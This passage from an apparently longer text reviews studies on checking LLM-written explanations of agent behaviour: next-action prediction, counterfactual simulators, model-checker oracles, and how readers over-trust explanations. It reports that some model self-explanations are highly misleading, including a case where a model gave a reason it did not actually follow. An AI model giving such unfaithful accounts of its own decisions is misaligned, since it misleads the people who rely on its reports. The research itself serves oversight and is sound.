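A correct account of an agent's intent should help someone foresee what it will do next. This can be checked for any agent, trained or hand-written, by waiting one step. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues first published in 2023, they sent GPT-4 a follow-up prompt after each explanation, asking it to predict the next action on the basis of what it had written. They scored both the predicted action and the reason GPT-4 gave for it. Each cell shows the action score first and the intent score second:

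| Decisions | Decision path | Samples | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 80% / 75% | 65% / 55% | 55% / 50% |
| Rescue, short-term | 40% / 75% | 75% / 75% | 65% / 65% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 85% / 85% | 80% / 70% | 80% / 75% |
| Search, long-term | 95% / 100% | 60% / 40% | 65% / 25% |
| Search, short-term | 80% / 95% | 45% / 45% | 50% / 35% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% / 95% | 5% / 5% | 30% / 10% |
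| Fixed | 40% / 25% | 65% / 0% | 35% / 0% |

With paths, GPT-4 predicted 80% to 95% of actions correctly in five of the seven rows and 40% in the other two, short-term Rescue and Fixed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to paths being local. When the engineer is about to clear some rubble, its path may not show where the next rubble is. GPT-4 still gave the right reason for the next action in 75% of the short-term Rescue cases, presumably because it predicted that the engineer would look for more rubble but could not predict which way it would go. GPT-4 predicted the action more accurately with the other two prompts, which both contained the whole state. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current state to the path.

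This problem was smaller for short-term Search decisions, probably because Search paths test many rooms for exploration and so often include the next target.

For Fixed agents, GPT-4 recognised the strategy from the path in 80% of cases but correctly predicted only 40% of the actions. A correct explanation can fail a check based on predicting actions, because knowing that an agent walks a set route isn't enough to predict the route.

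The scores of 65% and 0% for samples show that a wrong explanation can also pass this check. GPT-4 used both the agents' north–south pattern and the fact that they could not walk off the edge of the map.

An observer can come close to GPT-4's score with little understanding of the agent. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent walks up and down a column of five rooms, and guesses "north" or "south" at random when both are possible. The observer is always right at either end of the column, where the agent can move only one way, and right half the time in the three middle rooms. The agent spends a quarter of its steps at an end, so the observer is right in 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of cases.

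Zhang and colleagues present the Fixed case as an exception, and their table contains a second one. In long-term Search states with no record, GPT-4 predicted 13 of 20 actions correctly and gave the right reason for only five. At least eight of its correct predictions therefore came with a wrong reason. This can easily happen when the nearest rubble and the nearest unexplored room lie in the same direction.

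Prediction is the most useful check when the possible motives lead to different actions, which is true by definition after an ambiguous state. When given samples, GPT-4 named the wrong strategy in every ambiguous Search state and correctly predicted only one of the 20 next actions. Randomly chosen test states will include many where a wrong motive still leads to the right prediction.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between hallucinations in explanations and the accuracy of the resulting predictions. In short-term Rescue states, none of the path-based explanations contained a hallucination, yet only 40% of the predicted actions were right. In long-term Search states with no record, 60% of the explanations contained one and 65% of the predictions were right. An explanation may invent a detail about a distant room that has no effect on the next step, or it may get the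 facts right but the motive wrong. Checking an explanation's facts is therefore a separate task from checking its predictions.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

GPT-4 itself made these predictions after reading the record, so some of them may have come from the record rather than the explanation. Finding out what an explanation contributes requires comparing predictions made with and without it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with human participants, but not with GPT-4.

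Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design to study how language models explain their own answers. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

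gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained useful information about how the models decide.

Explanations from other models were nearly as useful. The researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations had produced a gain of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and the replacements produced 28.0% to 33.2%. This is encouraging for explaining agents, where the explainer is never the agent itself. But two language models that give the same answer may well have used similar criteria, and there is less reason to expect that of a language model and an agent trained by reinforcement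 learning.

Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against active intervention, but chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women. An average gain can hide errors like this, so a report on an explainer should also include the share of misleading explanations.

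### Asking a simulator

Prediction tests only what the agent does next in its current situation. A simulator can also show what the agent would have done in a different one. For example, trees A and B agree in every state that normally occurs. The simulator could create a state that does not normally occur, such as one with rubble in (2, 1) but (3, 0) already explored, to show which tree's rule the agent follows.

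Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS that lets the explainer run such experiments itself. They tested it on simulated traffic:

1. The explainer receives a user's question and a description of what the vehicles have done so far.
2. It sends the simulator a command. It can ask what a vehicle was doing at a certain time, make a vehicle act differently, remove a vehicle or add one.
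3. The simulator runs the scene and returns the vehicles' movements and measures such as speed and safety.
4. The explainer writes a provisional explanation.
5. It repeats the last three steps up to ten times, or stops when it has enough information, and then writes the final explanation.

In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. If the explainer removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. If the explainer keeps vehicle 1 and forces vehicle 0 to stay behind it, vehicle 0 loses speed and has less room. The two runs are good evidence that vehicle 0 changed lanes because of vehicle 1. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 got this backwards and explained that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

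Gyevnár and colleagues used ten scenarios with up to three questions each. In five, all drivers behave sensibly, in two, another driver behaves irrationally, and in three, a vehicle is hidden from view. Five language models wrote explanations with and without AXIS. Claude 3.5 acted as the judge and compared each explanation with an expert's on a scale from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's destination, or goal, and its next action. In an earlier version of the paper, Gyevnár and colleagues specify that it chose from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each cell shows the score without AXIS and then with it:

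| Explainer | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions. Explanations written without the simulator hardly helped, and one model's made its action predictions worse. With the simulator, four of the five models' explanations helped Claude predict the goal, but results for the next action were mixed. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the most correct explanations but did not lead to the best predictions. Gyevnár and colleagues think these explanations listed too many causes for Claude to follow.

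These gains are uncertain because the prediction scores have standard errors of about 10 percentage points. If the scores are independent, only Llama's improvement on actions is more than twice the standard error of the difference.

The comparison also favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round whose explanation Claude had scored highest for correctness and user preference combined, while the model without a simulator had only one attempt. If a judge's scores for equally good explanations varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five would score about 0.58 points higher on average than a single one, which is about as large as the biggest gain in correctness. The real effect is probably smaller, because the rounds build on each other and the selection also depended on preference. Intermediate explanations from single rounds often beat the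 model without a simulator, so selection may not account for all of the improvement.

The explainer does not affect the simulator's results, but it does choose which experiments to run. In the scenarios with an irrational driver, the models mostly ignored the odd behaviour. They seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules of the road, so they never simulated another vehicle breaking them. In the scenarios with hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden cause or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden, although the prompt had warned that some might be. An explainer that expects Rescue could fail in the same way if it only ever moved the rubble and never changed which rooms were unexplored. A person could prevent this by setting the list of experiments in advance.

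The method also needs a simulator that reproduces both the environment and the agents' policies. If the simulated drivers behave differently from the real ones, AXIS will find the causes of the simulated behaviour instead of the real behaviour.

### Exact answers from a model checker

If the environment is small enough, no judge or simulation run is necessary. A model checker is a program that analyses every state of a mathematical model and calculates the exact probability of an outcome, such as reaching a goal. Gross and Spieker use these results as an oracle, a source of known correct answers. They ask the explainer ten types of question:

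- **One state:** How likely is success from here? Does every successful route pass through this state, making it a bottleneck?
- **The actions in a state:** Which is best? Which is worst? How do they all rank?
- **A set of states:** Does it include a bottleneck? Does it include a dead end, from which success is impossible?
- **Two states:** Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which is the bottleneck?

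In one example, an agent in a five-by-five grid has to reach an exit at (4, 4) and avoid a trap at (2, 3). The agent is at (1, 3), and the explainer has to rank the four possible moves. To fill in the details, suppose the coordinates give the row and then the column, counted from the top left. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The trap ends the run, and there is no time limit.

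The trap is directly below the agent. In every other room, there is at least one move that cannot slip into the trap, so a careful agent that is still outside it will eventually reach the exit with probability 1. The value of each move is therefore the probability that it does not end in the trap:

| Move | Probability of entering the trap now | Probability of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 1.0 |
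| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correct ranking is up first, then left and right in either order, then down. An explainer that assumes the agent should head for the exit would probably put "right" first and fail. The ranking is exact only for this goal. If the agent also had to be quick, up might no longer be the best move.

Gross and Spieker tested three open models in seven environments, including a slippery grid, a stock market and the control of a dam. For each type of question, they selected up to 20 difficult cases, such as states in which two actions are almost equally good. These are the pass rates, with the environments in which Qwen3.5 did best and worst:

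| Model | All seven environments | Wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle | Factory scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% | 99% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| Random answers | 51% | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% | 48% | 54% |

Qwen3.5 was almost perfect on a famous river-crossing puzzle but only slightly better than random guessing on factory scheduling, so its 85% average doesn't mean it is reliable in a new environment. Its training data very likely included the solution to the puzzle, but the puzzle also involves no chance, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to memorization.

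The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, did worse than random answers on the difficult cases. On randomly chosen cases, it scored 55%, about the same as random answers (54%).

Gross and Spieker asked each question only once, so they have no direct evidence on whether a model repeats its wrong answers. Gemma 3 1B's scores suggest that a model might. When asked whether a set of states included a dead end, it scored exactly 50% in all seven environments, while the random answers scored between 35% and 65%. The correct answer was "yes" in half the cases, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score exactly 50%. If Gemma did this, repeating the questions would have produced perfect agreement and no improvement in accuracy.

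Gross and Spieker call passing these tests a necessary condition for faithful explanation. An explainer that can't locate the trap can't correctly explain why an agent avoided it. But the condition applies only to explanations that rely on such facts. Someone can correctly explain that a Fixed agent is following a set route without knowing which action would have been best.

An explainer that passes can still be unreliable, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour, not the agent's actual behaviour. For example, an explainer with a perfect score might say that the agent went up at (1, 3) to avoid the trap, when the agent goes up in every state. The explainer could also answer a direct question about the trap correctly but fail to mention the trap in a free-form explanation.

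According to Gross and Spieker, one can use a model checker in the same way to answer questions about a particular policy, though their tests include no such questions. For the engineer's ambiguous step east, one could compute the probability that the engineer clears the rubble in (2, 1) before exploring (3, 0). If the engineer is working alone, this probability is 0 under Search and 1 under Rescue. This would test the explanation's account of the agent's strategy, even for a trained network with no written goal. It would require a complete model of the site and a policy that depends only on the current state, so the state would have to include any memory the engineer has of which room it chose earlier.

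## What human readers make of the explanations

A rescue worker who asks why the engineer went east usually won't have a model checker or a list of the agent's goals. They can only read the explanation, compare it with what they can see, and decide how much to believe it. Zhang and colleagues ran three studies of how people do this, all in the search-and-rescue world.

### Which explanations people prefer

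In the first study, Zhang and colleagues showed 32 people ten decisions each, five by the medic and five by the engineer. For each decision, participants compared GPT-4's path-based explanation with two others, one from a template that put the decision path into words and one written by a human, and chose the more helpful of each pair.

In the second study, 40 people gave 1,106 answers. Zhang and colleagues added explanations that GPT-4 had written from state-action samples and let participants call two explanations equally helpful. Participants also saw what happened after the decision, so they could check whether the agent had gone where the explanation suggested.

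The 2025 study had 29 participants, mainly university students. They marked anything that seemed factually wrong or illogical, then rated their preference on a five-point scale.

| Path-based explanation against | 32 people (2023) | 40 people (2023) | 29 people (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Readers preferred path | Readers preferred path | Readers preferred path |
| State-action samples | Not in the study | Readers preferred path | No significant preference |
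| Human | No preference for human | No preference for human | Readers preferred human |

In 2025, the preference for paths over samples disappeared, and readers favoured the human explanations. The first change could be due to sample size, because the 2025 comparison rests on only 81 ratings and could have missed a modest preference. The second is harder to explain that way, since a smaller study is less likely to detect a real difference. The five-point scale may have picked up weak preferences, or people may have read more carefully because they had to look for errors, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell. The 2023 results showed only that readers did not clearly favour the human explanations, not that GPT-4's were as good.

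Readers can also find an explanation helpful when it isn't true of the agent. In interviews after the 2025 study, some participants recognised that an explanation written from samples did not fit the agent's strategy, yet they liked it at least as much as the path-based one. They judged it by whether it was plausible, reasoning that it could be right for an agent with a different policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people accept explanations too readily, which may have distorted the ratings.

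### Predicting the next move

The 2025 study also tested whether explanations help people predict what the agent will do. Participants watched an animation of the agent's moves so far and predicted the next one. They then read one explanation, marked any errors in it and predicted again.

People predicted significantly better with path-based explanations than with no explanation, with templates or with explanations from samples. It is unclear how much better, because the main text and the appendix attach the same three odds ratios to different comparisons:

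| Odds ratio | Main text: path against | Appendix: path against |
|---|---|---|
| 14.15 | State-action samples | No explanation |
| 18.14 | Template | State-action samples |
| 4.01 | No explanation | Template |

The odds of a correct prediction are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. To see how much the labels matter, suppose that people were right half the time without an explanation, and that the three ratios can be combined. They would then imply these accuracies:

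| Explanation | Main text's labels | Appendix's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Path | 80% | 93% |
| State-action samples | 22% | 44% |
| Template | 18% | 78% |

If the main text's labels are right, people did much better with no explanation than with a template or an explanation from samples, but if the appendix's are right, the template helped them a lot. Either is possible. Participants had instructions to base their second prediction on the explanation, so a misleading one could have led them to abandon a correct guess. But a template repeats the conditions on the decision path, which could have helped some readers identify the agent's target.

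People always made the unaided prediction first, so some of the improvement over no explanation may come from a second look at the same decision, whichever set of labels is used.

Zhang and colleagues also report that path-based explanations worked about as well as human ones for prediction. The test used the 16 pairs in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of ten to six. With so few pairs, only a split of 13 to three or wider would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

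### Whether readers notice hallucinations

In the 2025 study, the errors that participants marked did not significantly match the actual hallucinations (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609). A ratio of 1 would mean that people marked faulty and sound explanations equally often, and a higher ratio that they marked faulty ones more often.

This estimate is too imprecise to show that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, though Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence of that. Its standard error, 0.942 on the logarithmic scale, gives a 95% range of about 0.26 to 10. If people wrongly marked 20% of the sound explanations, for example, they could have caught anywhere from 6% to 72% of the faulty ones. The study therefore leaves open whether readers can reliably spot hallucinations.

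The preference results are a little more informative. In the second study, half the explanations written from samples contained a hallucination, but this did not significantly affect how readers compared them with path-based ones. In 2025, readers were less likely to prefer a path-based explanation to a template if the path-based one contained a real hallucination (odds ratio 0.35, p = 0.037). This suggests that they noticed something, but it was the only significant result among four such tests, and four independent tests would produce at least one by chance about 19% of the time.

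Real hallucinations had no significant effect on people's predictions, which matches the earlier result for GPT-4's predictions. Errors that people only thought they had found were associated with worse predictions in one of four comparisons. Some readers may have rejected a sound explanation because they thought it was wrong.

### Readers who expect the same thing as the explainer

Wrong explanations are especially hard to catch when they match what the reader already believes. Zhang and colleagues saw this in two studies, of five and ten people, in which participants could question GPT-4 about an explanation. In the second study, participants had five minutes to chat about each decision, then reported whether the chat had helped them understand the agent.

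Like GPT-4, people often assumed the agent would follow Rescue. They found the first explanation sufficient when the agent did so, but when it followed Search, its actions surprised them and they found the chat helpful. The first paper even describes agents that explored before rescuing anyone as "sub-optimal".

This is a problem for any plan that relies on the reader as a safeguard. Suppose the engineer takes an ambiguous step east while exploring, and the explainer wrongly gives rubble as the reason. The reader can see the rubble on the map and already expected the engineer to go there, so they have no reason to open the chat, even though it would be most useful here.

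The chat studies also measured only whether people felt helped, not whether GPT-4's answers were right. Its answer about the unrescued victim, for instance, was probably misleading.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

One way to make readers more careful is to give them a visible reason for doubt. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with factual questions. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which the participants did not know. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. These are the shares of people who gave the same answer as Theta:

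| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with the wrong answers from the start because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, though 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. Reading the pages seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

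For an agent, the closest equivalent to citing a source would be to link each claim to the condition in the record that supports it, or to the room on the map. This would help a reader notice when an explanation mentions rubble that isn't there, but not when the rubble is real and the explanation gives the wrong motive.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not.

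Kim and colleagues did not add these contradictions themselves, so the difference could partly be due to the three questions in which they occurred. Either way, about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted.

### Showing several answers at once

Contradictions can also appear between samples. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers edited ChatGPT's text so that the passages differed only in the answer, the details that went with it and the wording.

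People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI but understood the content better. The improvement in understanding was significant with two passages but not with three. Some participants said the conflict had made them stop and think.

When the passages agreed, people almost always followed them. Nineteen participants first answered correctly, then read one, two or three passages that all gave the wrong answer. Eighteen of them switched. But all three who read only one passage also switched, so the experiment can't show how much agreement between passages added to the effect.

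When two of three passages supported one answer and the third disagreed, people who had not started with the majority's answer switched to it in 27 of 38 cases (71%) where it was right and in 11 of 16 (69%) where it was wrong. The dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, but no better at following it only when it was right.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 participants either one GPT-4 answer or ten at once. They found that the number of answers had no significant effect on trust or workload. In interviews, several participants took consistency as a sign of accuracy, and one said they would not have checked the answer with a search engine if the main point was always the same.

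A logic puzzle in that study shows the risk. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira instead. A reader who chose the most common answer would get the puzzle wrong, though a careful one might notice that some of the eight contradict themselves. Disagreement among answers did not always lower trust, as one participant thought that varied answers made the model seem more knowledgeable.

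Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used a set-up closer to that for explaining agents. Their advisers were decision trees, and GPT-4o turned each tree's most influential features into a short explanation. In the main experiments, a total of 348 participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They made an initial prediction, read advice from one, three or five trees, and then made a final prediction.

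Each tree that served as an adviser was right in exactly 70% of the test cases, so none was better overall. People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. Strong consensus made people rely too much on the advice. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. This suggests that showing explanations from a few surrogate trees could be useful, but showing ten probably would not.

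### When agreement means nothing

In most of these experiments, agreement could have been a reasonable clue to accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge, with advice from GPT-5.1, whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The model assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the verdict based on both, while others saw all three.

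The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the other two verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement between those two therefore did not make the advice any more likely to be right, as with an explainer that names Rescue in every ambiguous state.

| | Combined verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People followed correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
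| People overruled wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Seeing all three verdicts made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right, but only when the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Seeing those two verdicts conflict did not change people's decisions.

More information raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% with the combined verdict alone to 66.9% with all three verdicts and explanations. But this was because the advice was usually right and people followed it more often. Always following it would have made 75% of their decisions correct. With an explainer that was usually wrong about Search agents, the same increase in trust would make readers' judgments of those agents worse.

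### Ways to display doubt

None of these experiments used explanations of an agent's decisions, so they can only suggest how to present them. There are four main options.

A single explanation is the easiest to read, but it doesn't show that another sample might have named a different motive. It may also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation.

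Two or three explanations with different motives would show readers what they are choosing between. Ten samples would mostly repeat one another, so it makes sense to show one explanation for each motive. It may also be better to leave out how many samples named each motive, since Lee and colleagues' participants followed two-to-one majorities about equally often whether the majority was right or wrong.

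A score is quick to read, but readers can easily mistake "90% agreement" for a 90% chance that the explanation is right. A safer score would be the percentage of past explanations with similar agreement that named the correct motive. In the earlier example of an explainer that always names Rescue, this score would be 50%. Calculating it requires past decisions with known motives.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not add much to the uncertainty score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's average confidence in their decisions was almost the same in all three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. Their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

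**No explanation when agreement is low.** Leaving out an explanation can prompt people to look further. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it gave one.

But the rule works only if the explainer is less consistent when it is wrong. Take the three invented explainers from the discussion of agreement, each of which faces 50 Rescue states and 50 Search states and favours Rescue in all of them. If the system shows an explanation only when all ten samples agree, the results are:

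| Samples naming Rescue in Rescue states | Samples naming Rescue in Search states | Explanations shown | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 50 | 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50 | 0% |

With the third explainer, the rule would hide every correct explanation and show every wrong one. Readers would see only unanimous explanations, and might trust them more if they knew about the rule.

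Mishra and colleagues suggest almost the reverse, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict so that agreement can't persuade anyone. They also recommend telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability, since their participants made no use of conflicts on their own. For the ambiguous step east, the display could list both motives, with a note that the record fits either.

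This still depends on the samples containing both motives, so there is no conflict to show if all ten name Rescue. The system could instead prompt the explainer to make the best case for each behaviour on a fixed list. The reader would then see a case for Search even if the explainer would never have named it otherwise. But a language model can probably make a plausible case for a behaviour that the record rules out, and the interviews suggest that some readers would accept it.
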